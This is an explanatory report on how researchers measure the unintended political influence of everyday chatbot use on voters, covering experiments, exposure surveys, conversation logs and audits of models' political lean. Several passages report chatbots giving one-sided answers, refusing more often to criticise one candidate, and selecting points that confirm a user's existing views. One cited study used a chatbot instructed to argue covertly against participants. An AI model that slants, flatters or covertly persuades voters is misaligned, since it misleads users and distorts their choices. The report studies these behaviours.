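# Measuring the Unintended Political Influence of Everyday Chatbot Use on Voters

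## What is measured when a chatbot was not asked to persuade

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text. People use chatbots for meal plans and job applications, and some also ask about candidates, policies and ballots. The answers may change their views or votes, although nobody intended that. Researchers study this with surveys, experiments and audits of the answers.

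The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter and self-described liberal Democrat, photographed her ballot before the 2026 primary and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude first refused. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. She was torn over the mayor's race, where she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

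Nobody can tell from Taylor's story whether the chatbot changed her vote. She might have settled on Bass anyway after reading a voter guide or calling a friend, and she had steered the conversation herself by asking for progressive sources. The effect of the conversation is the difference between what she did and what she would have done without it, and nobody can observe the latter. Most of the methods below are ways around that problem.

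### Which influence counts

Unintended influence is a change in a user's political views or vote that neither the user nor the chatbot's maker sought. Anthropic has said that answers on political topics should help users "reach their own conclusions", and OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT neutral, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of the companies' aims, since the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models. A user's aim can also be unclear. Taylor, for example, wanted a recommendation but not a push towards any particular candidate.

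Researchers cannot observe intentions, so they control the instructions instead. They don't tell the chatbot to argue for a side, then check whether people's views shift anyway. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "unintended LLM influence" in this sense. Its prompt told the models to discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with a voter, but did not tell them to persuade. Even this prompt is a small departure from the unmodified chatbot the public uses.

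In instructed persuasion, by contrast, researchers tell the chatbot which position to argue for. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers prompted an LLM to use one of eight strategies to persuade British participants of a stance chosen in advance. Such experiments indicate how far a chatbot can shift people's views when it is told to, so they are a useful comparison but a poor estimate of the influence of everyday use.

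A campaign's own bot also falls outside the definition, even if the same LLM writes its messages, because the campaign is trying to win the voter over. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting with AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Respondents for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) had to imagine such a chatbot, one that tries to change their opinion "in line with the campaign's goals".

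Lean is a systematic tendency of a chatbot's answers to favour one side. A chatbot can lean without influencing anyone. Potter and colleagues had 18 models cast simulated votes in the 2024 presidential race, 100 times each, and 16 of the models chose Biden every time. No voters took part, so the exercise measured the models' lean and not their influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the general point that the views a model expresses and its influence on users "need not move together".

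### From exposure to votes

Political scientists have long split persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this split to chatbots and complain that most research covers only acceptance, because participants in an experiment have the message put in front of them. For everyday use and elections the chain needs more links:

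- exposure: how many voters ask a chatbot about politics;
- lean: which side the answers favour, and how often;
- shift: how far one conversation moves a person;
- persistence: how much of the shift remains days or weeks later;
- votes: how much of what remains shows up at the ballot box.

The effect on the vote can be estimated by multiplying the rates at each step from chatbot use to ballot. Take an invented electorate of one million, in which 20%, or 200,000 people, ask a chatbot about a race between candidates A and B. Suppose 60% of them get answers that favour A, 10% get answers that favour B, and the rest get neither, for a net lean of 50 percentage points towards A. If 4 in 100 people who get a leaning answer change their preference to the side it favours, 4,800 move to A and 800 move to B, a net shift of 4,000 to A. If half of that shift lasts until election day, 2,000 remain, and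 if half of those turn into votes, A gains 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate.

A chatbot's influence on an election is the product of several factors, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Even a strong political lean has no effect if nobody asks the chatbot about politics, or if the resulting shift in opinion fades before the vote. Aldahoul and colleagues found leans in the models, but no detectable effect on opinion when the models conversed without steering.

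The multiplication is cruder than it looks because lean is the hardest factor to measure. A model can look moderate overall because its strong positions on different topics cancel out, as Aldahoul and colleagues found, so an average lean of zero does not mean zero lean on the issue a voter asked about. A carefully balanced answer may also move people towards one side if that side's best facts were new to them. The zero rule holds only if lean includes this kind of imbalance.

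The links also depend on each other. Multiplying average exposure by the average shift in a general sample overestimates the influence if the people who ask about politics are mostly firm partisans who barely shift, and underestimates it if they are mostly undecided.

### Building the missing comparison

People who choose to ask a chatbot about politics probably differ from people who do not. They may be younger or less sure of their vote, and either could explain why the two groups vote differently. Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who has the conversation, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, which makes little difference in a large sample. The effect is the average answer of the group that had the conversation minus the average answer of the control group, which did not.

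The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had most participants discuss policy proposals with a chatbot, while a quarter chatted with one about travel. Both groups talked to a machine, so the novelty of doing so cannot explain a difference between them. Potter and colleagues had their control group write down thoughts on political questions, because putting thoughts into words can itself affect a view. One of their participants said that writing had increased their confidence in the position they expressed. In Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot*, California voters used either a chatbot or the official voter guide to answer questions about a ballot measure. An effect of zero in that study would mean that the chatbot influenced votes no differently from the guide, though both could still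 have influenced them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy, another used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Because every group used a chatbot, the design can measure the added effect of covert arguing but not the effect of ordinary use.

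Most of these experiments also measure opinion before and after. That change alone is not enough to measure the chatbot's effect, because opinions also shift between surveys for other reasons. If the treated group goes from 50 to 54 on a 100-point scale and the control group goes from 50 to 51, the effect is 3 points, not 4.

The "before" answer mainly adds precision. Suppose each group has 500 people and individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 points. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of about 1.9 points, meaning it typically varies by about that much through chance alone, so an effect of 3 points is hard to tell from noise. But people's earlier answers predict their later ones well. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, adjusting for the first answer cuts the unexplained spread from 30 points to about 13 and the standard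 error to about 0.8, which makes the same 3-point effect easy to distinguish from noise. The drawback is that asking twice may reveal the study's purpose to participants.

Researchers must also choose whether to ask about attitudes, vote intentions or votes. An attitude is a view on a policy or a politician, and a vote intention is how someone says they will vote. Because the ballot is secret, researchers usually have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted. Ash and colleagues measured intentions separately from reported votes by surveying people in three waves: a knowledge quiz first, voting intentions a week later, and self-reported turnout and vote after election day.

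A chatbot's effect on votes may not be simply a smaller version of its effect on attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that were instructed to persuade, and the versions that moved attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a real petition. Signing a petition is not voting, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring votes from an attitude scale.

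### Points, standard deviations and percentages

Effect sizes come in three units, and the same result can look tiny in one and large in another.

The simplest way to report an effect is in scale points. If the treated group ends up 3 points above the control group on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is 3 points. That number can't be compared directly with a result from a five-point scale, so researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD). With an SD of 30, a 3-point shift is 3/30 = 0.1 SD. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.2, the equivalent shift is 0.12 points.

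Percentage points apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person supports a measure or would vote for a candidate. Here the result depends on how many people stand near the dividing line. Put the line at 50, so that anyone above it counts as a yes, and move everybody up by 3 points. Only people who started between 47 and 50 change their answer. Three invented groups of 100 voters, all with an SD of about 30, come out very differently:

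| Where the 100 voters start | Shift in SD | Voters who cross 50 | Change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 0.1 | about 3 | 3 percentage points |
| 50 voters at 20, 50 at 80 | 0.1 | none | 0 percentage points |
| 40 voters at 16, 20 at 48, 40 at 84 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 percentage points |

For a small shift in attitudes, the change in percentage points is roughly the shift multiplied by the percentage of people per scale point at the cutoff between voting one way and the other. The same shift in standard deviations can therefore change the vote by different numbers of percentage points. In a polarised electorate with nobody near the cutoff, attitudes can shift without changing any votes. On an obscure ballot measure, a small shift might change the result because many people are close to indifferent.

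Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report shifts of 0.034 SD for covert persuasion and 0.36 SD for the open conversation, which they give as equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no item. The open conversation's effect is therefore about 11 times as large in SDs but 21 times as large in percentage points. Rounding cannot explain all of this difference, although chance variation in the smaller effect might.

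Reporting the effect as a vote margin makes it look larger still. Potter and colleagues asked participants to divide 100% between Biden and Trump. After the conversations, Biden's average share was 1.6 points higher, while the simulated margin between the candidates had widened by 3.9 points. Both figures come from the same answers, but the margin counts a person at exactly 50% as undecided and a person at 51% for Biden as a full Biden vote. A person who crosses from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one.

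### When the average is zero

Suppose a conversation moves every left-wing user 5 points to the left and every right-wing user 5 points to the right, and there are equal numbers of each. The net change is zero because the opposite shifts cancel out when averaged. The gross change is the average size of the shifts regardless of direction, which is 5 points.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that chatbot answers shift towards the political ideology a user states, which could push users apart while leaving their average position unchanged. Users can also move in opposite directions because they react differently to the same political lean. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, some Trump supporters warmed to Biden after talking to models that favoured him, while others became firmer in their support for Trump.

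Net change decides who wins an election. Gross change matters for how divided the voters are, and it is much harder to measure. Averaging the size of each person's before-and-after change overstates it, because people give somewhat different answers on two occasions even when nothing has happened in between. The control group's answers vary in the same way, so the control group has to serve as the baseline for gross change, as it does for net change. An experiment also cannot show what the conversation did to any one person, because the same person cannot be observed both with and without it.

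Researchers therefore look for signs of gross change. They can estimate effects separately for predefined groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, or test whether opinions became more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues tested the spread and found that it was wider after the policy conversations, but not clearly wider than in the control group. Both checks can miss opposite shifts within a group if its average and spread stay the same.

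### Influence and harm

An effect size does not show whether the change was for the better. Proposition 33, on California's November 2024 ballot, would have repealed a state law that stopped cities from imposing rent control on newly built homes. If two voters each moved 3 points on it, their data would look the same even if one had learned from a chatbot that new buildings were exempt and the other had read a statistic the chatbot made up.

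Hewitt and colleagues accept that a user who changes a view after learning the details of a complex policy may have benefited. They see the danger in political bias that shifts support undemocratically, influence that does not depend on the truth, and deception or other ways of bypassing a person's own judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

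The line is hard to apply because a chatbot's answer can be accurate in every sentence, and so pass a fact-check, yet still favour one side through what it leaves out. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, described to NPR a chatbot that picks out points that support the user's existing views, leaving the user "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

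Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls as an external benchmark. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same survey again. If conversations with a chatbot move people in the same direction as deliberation did, that counts in the chatbot's favour. The test is sensible but, as they acknowledge, partial, because two processes can push opinion the same way by very different means, and a chatbot that moves people the other way may occasionally have drawn on better information.

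## How many voters ask chatbots about politics

Exposure is the first step in how chatbot use might affect votes, and it seems the easiest to measure because researchers can ask people about it. Published estimates for American adults still range from 8% to 44%, mostly because the surveys ask different questions.

### What the surveys found

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the UK general election of 4 July 2024. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They asked whether people had used a chatbot in the last four weeks "for information or advice" on any of a list of topics, including "UK current affairs or political issues (including information about the UK general election)". Of the chatbot users,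 32% selected this topic, which comes to 13% of eligible voters.

The paper describes the 13% as people who sought information relevant to their electoral choice, and its abstract says they did so in the week before the election. The survey question covered a wider range of topics and a longer period, so the 13% includes somebody who asked ChatGPT about the war in Ukraine three weeks before polling day. When the same respondents were given a list of sources and marked the ones they had used to find out about political issues or current affairs, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. The chatbot figure is probably lower here because a person who once asked a chatbot about a tax policy remembers the conversation when prompted, but doesn't think of the chatbot as a source of political news.

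Several American surveys followed in 2026. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers Pew Research Center polling on the midterm elections, and *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covers Pew polling on news in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives results from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers two questions that the polling firm Change Research put to registered voters. *Views on AI in elections* (2026) is by Verasight, another commercial pollster.

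| Source | Dates and sample | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024, 2,499 UK adults eligible to vote | Used chatbots to find out about political issues or current affairs, past four weeks | 9% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Same people | Asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues, past four weeks | 13% |
| Verasight | 6–16 March 2026, 1,000 US adults | Gave any reason for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |
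| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | 5–10 May 2026, 1,892 US registered voters | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Haner | 24–30 August 2026, US adults | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Van Green | 12–18 October 2026, 5,273 US adults | Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

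### Why the figures differ

The two autumn polls are the most puzzling pair. AP-NORC got 21% and Pew got 8%, less than a month apart, and the margins of error (2.9 and 1.5 points) are far too small to explain the gap. One difference is that AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and may not have gone on to do so, while Pew counted people who said they were already using it.

The other difference is that AP-NORC asked about "AI" and Pew asked about chatbots, so a voter who reads the AI-written summary above a page of Google results could truthfully answer yes to AP-NORC and no to Pew. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to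 use a chatbot. Nobody knows what share of those political searches bring up a summary. If the share is large, more voters see LLM-written political text through search than through chatbots, although in search they get a paragraph they did not ask for rather than a conversation.

Verasight's 44% is probably partly due to the question's wording. The pollster asked people why they turned to chatbots for political information, which assumed that everyone did. People who never do had to choose an option that contradicted the question, and 56% did. But the 44% also includes people who have done so very rarely, and Pew's news figures are not far below it when they include rare users too. Another 20% of Haner's respondents get news from chatbots "rarely", which brings the total who ever do so to 35%.

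Some of the gaps between these figures come from different denominators. Pew's 8% of adults is the same finding as 15% of chatbot users, because about half of adults use chatbots. The British 13% and 32% differ for the same reason. The share of users suits a company that wants to know how people use its product. Studying an election requires the share of voters, which none of the American figures quite provides, since many adults do not vote in midterms and even registered voters often stay home.

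How a poll recruits people also affects its results. Pew and AP-NORC draw on panels of randomly selected adults and interview some of them by telephone. Change Research found its respondents through digital advertisements and text messages, and all of them answered online, as did the British respondents. People who are easy to reach online are probably more likely than others to use a chatbot. Even random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because only 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered this survey, after refusals and dropouts over the years.

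Pew's 8% is the best single estimate of active use for the 2026 midterms, because its poll had the largest sample and asked about what people were doing at the time. The figure is probably too low for the whole campaign, because the interviews ended 16 days before the election and many people first look at their ballot just before they fill it in. All these polls predate the vote, so it is not known how many of the people who told AP-NORC they planned to use a chatbot did so.

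It is clearer that chatbot use is growing than how common it is now. The share of people who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year, according to Haner, though only 1% of adults prefer to get news that way. For comparison, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 4% of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004.

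### What the logs contain

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Records of real chatbot conversations avoid both problems. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them.

Zu defines political conversations broadly. A conversation counts if at least one of the user's messages concerns public power or government, which includes questions about benefit forms and drafts of complaints to an agency. Two LLMs sorted the messages, and Zu checked the main one against 3,000 hand-coded messages. That model missed 8% of the messages the human coders considered political and wrongly flagged 21% of the rest, so the 3.9% estimate is more likely too high than too low.

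The rate also depends heavily on where the conversations come from. Political conversations made up 3.3% of WildChat, the largest collection, which comes from users of a public version of ChatGPT who agreed to the release of their data. They made up 3.9% of LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site where people compare models. The rate was 18.7% in ShareChat, which contains conversations that users chose to share by link, presumably because people share political conversations more readily than those about routine tasks.

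Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, or about 0.16% of all conversations (roughly 5,000 out of 3.2 million). The collection runs from April 2023 to July 2025, which includes the whole 2024 presidential campaign.

Among British chatbot users, 32% asked about politics, although only about 3% of conversations are political. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations. Suppose 100 users have 30 conversations each in a month, for a total of 3,000. If 32 of them bring up politics in three conversations each, 96 conversations are political, or 3.2% of the total.

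Even if only a small share of chatbot use is political, it can add up to many conversations. Zu notes that by July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and handled 18 billion messages a week. If only 1% of those messages were political, that would be 180 million a week, or about one per user every four weeks. The 1% is an assumption, because Zu's rates are for conversations rather than messages, and none of the three collections is a random sample of ChatGPT's users. The OpenAI and Anthropic usage reports that Zu cites do not estimate political use.

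Political content appeared in 2.6% of WildChat conversations with a single user message and in 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Length alone would produce an increase, because each extra message is another chance for politics to come up. If each message independently had a 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of eleven-message conversations would include political content, twice the rate Zu found. Zu takes the increase as a sign that people work through political problems in long exchanges, which may be true, but the increase alone doesn't show it.

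WildChat also records users' rough location, which gives some idea of use beyond Britain and the United States. Political conversations made up 5.8% of the total in sub-Saharan Africa, 4.7% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2.3% in North America. People in some countries may be using chatbots in place of scarce or censored news. Where few people use chatbots, those who do may also be unusually political, and the logs don't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

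### Who asks

Age makes the biggest difference. The news site Fingerlakes1.com (2026) reports Pew's finding that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. Chatbot use in general follows a broadly similar age pattern, so younger chatbot users may be no more inclined than older ones to ask about elections. In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 expected to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. Voters of colour were more likely to expect this than white voters (21% against 12%), and men were slightly more likely than women (17% against 13%).

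Differences by party are smaller. In the congressional elections, 15% of people backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans said they were likely to ask. Independents were the most reluctant, with 68% saying they were "very unlikely" to ask, compared with 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

The most important figure for judging influence is the share of undecided voters who planned to use chatbots, which was only 9%. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* argues that chatbots could be decisive in close races because their users include many young voters and voters of colour, groups that have recently been easy to persuade. The 9% figure, which it also reports, is evidence against this. Undecided voters were also less likely to plan on using every other source in the poll, which suggests that many of them are not very interested in politics. None of these surveys breaks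 down chatbot use by political interest, so this is the closest they come to measuring it.

A voter can be certain about the party, though, and still not know which candidate to choose. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat, faced 61 candidates for governor and used Claude to choose between the last two on his list, both Democrats, according to a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, and Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta, also consulted chatbots before primaries. Voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for down-ballot races with little news coverage. A poll about Congress would record most of these people as decided. If they are typical, exposure is concentrated in the contests where a party label helps least, and a national average is of little use for measuring it there.

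### Facts, comparisons and recommendations

Most people who ask chatbots about elections say they want facts. Among those Pew surveyed who used chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Practical matters such as registration and polling places were a topic for 40%, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. These percentages are based on 427 people and have a margin of error of 5.7 points.

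Forty per cent of the 8% is about 3% of all adults. In AP-NORC's poll, 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, about three times as many. AP-NORC's figure for election information in general was also roughly three times as high. A much larger share, 37%, said in Verasight's poll that they would be very or somewhat comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate in the midterms. This share was 48% among people aged 30 to 49 and 22% among those 65 and over.

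The logs have a similar mix. Across the three collections, 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 12% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9% expressed an opinion or argued. That share is sensitive to events. Zu found that American users' political conversations became more opinionated and heated after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race for Donald Trump, when voting had already ended.

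Requests for facts and requests for a recommendation are harder to separate than these categories suggest. Johnson, who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. It did not name one at first, so he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. In a survey, Johnson might well say that he had looked up candidates' positions, even though ChatGPT had suggested a candidate. More people may therefore have received help choosing than the 40% who say they wanted it.

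### When people say a chatbot changed their mind

Luettgau and colleagues asked people who had used chatbots for political information whether the replies had influenced their perspective on the issues, and 47% said yes while 53% said no. Of those who named a direction, 63% said the influence was liberal and 37% conservative. Yet 62% thought the chatbot had been politically neutral.

Forty percent of respondents reported that a chatbot had influenced their voting intentions. Of these, 79% said it had encouraged them to vote and the rest said it had discouraged them, so the figure is mostly about turnout. The paper does not report how many people switched party.

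These answers are useful, but they measure whether people think a chatbot influenced them, not whether it did. A user who sees a slanted selection of facts may not notice and will report no influence. Another may credit the chatbot with a conclusion that any source would have led to. In the team's experiments, for example, participants who researched issues with a search engine moved in a progressive direction about as far as those who used a chatbot. A person in the chatbot group could honestly report a liberal influence even if Google would have had the same effect.

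Voters also differ in what they would have done without a chatbot. Powers spent about an hour on his ballot with Claude and recalled spending some 20 hours on research the time before, so for him the chatbot replaced a lot of reading. The same answer from the same chatbot could have a much larger effect on someone who would otherwise have done no research and either guessed or left the line blank.

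### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

Without random assignment, comparing people who ask chatbots about politics with people who do not would be misleading, if only because the two groups differ in age. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, half are under 50 and half are older, and they use chatbots for election information at Pew's rates of 11% and 4%, respectively. Candidate A has the support of 60% of the younger half and 45% of the older half, and chatbots have no effect on anyone.

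| | Users | Of whom back A | Non-users | Of whom back A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 55 | 33 | 445 | 267 |
| 50 and over | 20 | 9 | 480 | 216 |
| All | 75 | 42 (56%) | 925 | 483 (52%) |

Users back candidate A by almost 4 points more than non-users, even though the chatbot had no effect. Comparing people of the same age removes this gap, and researchers can also compare people of the same party, race or education. They can't do this for traits that nobody recorded, such as curiosity, spare time, trust in technology, or growing doubt about one's usual party. Doubt is a particular problem because a lifelong Republican who has begun to waver may go to a chatbot because of it and then vote Democratic. In the data, this looks the same as the chatbot changing that person's vote.

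Selection can also hide an effect. If undecided voters rarely ask chatbots about politics, most users will have settled views, and they will seem stable compared with non-users even if the chatbot changes some of their views. Researchers can't treat the raw gap between users and non-users as an upper or lower limit on the effect, because they don't know in advance whether selection makes the gap too large or too small.

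A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would help show whether the change in views came after the first conversation. In 2025 Luettgau and colleagues called field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour "extremely sparse", and the surveys above were each taken at a single point in time. Even a good panel study could miss the order of events for the wavering Republican, whose doubts, questions and change of vote might all fall between two interviews.

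A stronger design would encourage a random half of a sample to ask a chatbot about the election and leave the other half alone. If encouragement raised use from 8% to 28%, and the encouraged half then voted for a candidate at a rate 0.4 percentage points higher, the effect on those who used a chatbot because of the encouragement would be 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2 points. Participants would still ask their own questions and use chatbots in their usual way. But the sample would have to be very large. With 10,000 voters and a close race, chance alone would typically move the difference between the halves by about 1 point, more than twice the 0.4-point difference in this example.

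## Which way ordinary answers lean

Audits of chatbots have mostly found a lean to the left, in Western Europe as well as the United States, though one audit of voting advice found a pull towards the far right. Audits do not involve voters. Researchers put the same questions to a chatbot many times, score the answers, and compare the scores with a reference point such as the views of the public. The size of the measured lean depends on the method, and the questions, the scoring rule and the reference point can each change the result.

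### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the chatbot a political quiz meant for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion. The chatbot rates its agreement with each one, and the combined ratings place it on an economic scale and a social scale.

For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave this test and a shorter Pew quiz to seven chatbots. They asked every question three times in separate chats and kept the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options. The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly scored on the left.

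Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an option but called the choice arbitrary. Voters rarely ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a slogan, so a forced answer may have little to do with what they read when they ask about a candidate's tax plan.

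### Comparison with voters and legislators

Where the centre of a political quiz falls depends on how it was designed. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing 31 models with real people. They asked the models how they would vote on bills from the 2023–24 Congress, on 59 Supreme Court cases, and on 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. For the bills, they used a statistical method that places legislators and models on one map, with those who vote alike close together, so nobody has to label a bill left or right. Democrats end up at one end of the main axis and Republicans at the other, and a model's place depends on whose votes its answers resemble.

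The models fell between the parties on that axis. On a second axis, which political scientists associate with civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of the Democrats in Congress. Among ordinary voters, most models were closest to strong Democrats. So the same model can look moderate or strongly liberal, depending on the comparison group.

The strong liberal and conservative positions that cancel out in the average differ from model to model. Mistral Nemo, from the French company Mistral, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and police. GPT-4o was the most consistently partisan, with positions close to those of strong Democrats or further left on nearly every issue.

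These positions may not carry over into ordinary answers. The prompts told the models to pretend to be a voter, a judge or a member of Congress, and to choose between options such as "support" and "oppose". A model that chooses "oppose" for a gun law might still set out both sides in a longer answer.

### Open questions

Open questions are closer to what voters type. In 2024, alongside the simulated election in which nearly all of their 18 models always voted for Biden, Potter and colleagues asked open questions about the effects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. They asked each question ten times and collected 48,600 answers. They then measured how often the models refused, how long the answers were and how positive the wording was.

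| Question | Refusals, Biden | Refusals, Trump | Words, Biden | Words, Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effects of his policies | 15.8% | 21.0% | 170 | 147 |
| Negative effects of his policies | 35.6% | 16.9% | 144 | 165 |

The models were about twice as likely to refuse to criticise Biden's policies as Trump's. Software that scores text by its positive and negative words also rated answers to neutral questions as more positive about Biden's policies. Tone is the weakest of these measures, because an accurate description of a plan to deport people contains more negative words than one of a plan to build clinics.

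Potter and colleagues also found signs that part of the lean comes from a late stage of training. An LLM first learns to continue text, and the developer then trains it to follow instructions, partly with human ratings of its answers. Mixtral, another Mistral model, voted for Trump 53 times out of 100 before this second stage and never after it. Llama 3, from Meta, went from 15 Trump votes to none, but all 15 had come when the prompt listed Trump first, so they may have been due more to the order of the names than to politics.

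Those models are long out of date. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer models and sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The results below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Arya is the chatbot of Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises its "conservative principles".

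| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers, but it looks balanced overall because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancel out. Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced chatbots.

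The test was small and artificial. GPT-5.5's only purely right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total, so the Post must have asked about 30 questions. It also capped answers at 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. That leaves little room for two sides, so the test probably exaggerates how one-sided the answers are in normal use. The cap doesn't explain the differences between models, though, since Gemini nearly always fitted both sides in. On some topics, The Decoder notes, the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so leaving it out there is not obviously a bias.

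Researchers can also ask people to judge the answers. In a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models (described in Harrison, 2025). But most of the British users surveyed by Luettgau and colleagues thought their chatbot had been neutral. People probably notice slant more easily when a researcher asks about it.

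Some audits combine political lean with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection." Readers cannot tell from the combined figure how many answers leaned, or which way.

### Simulated users

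A single answer can't show where a longer conversation leads, so some researchers have an LLM play the user. Burn-Murdoch did this for the Financial Times in March 2026 in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. The chatbots discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study with simulated users, according to the news site Hvylya. Half of these users were given no political background, and the other half had views modelled on those of real Americans.

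All the chatbots pulled away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left by similar amounts. On average, the chatbots still pulled away from the extremes when they had information about the user's politics.

Burn-Murdoch's analysis used simulated users and measured which way their conversations with the chatbots went. It contains no evidence that anybody changed their mind, although Burn-Murdoch writes that the chatbots "nudge people". UnHerd (2026) published a critique calling the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science.

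Chatbots' pull toward the middle and their leftward lean may also be the same finding. A chatbot that argues for the same centre-left position with every user is to the left of most users and to the right of the far left. It will therefore seem to moderate extremists on both sides, even if it doesn't try to be balanced.

### Agreeing with the user

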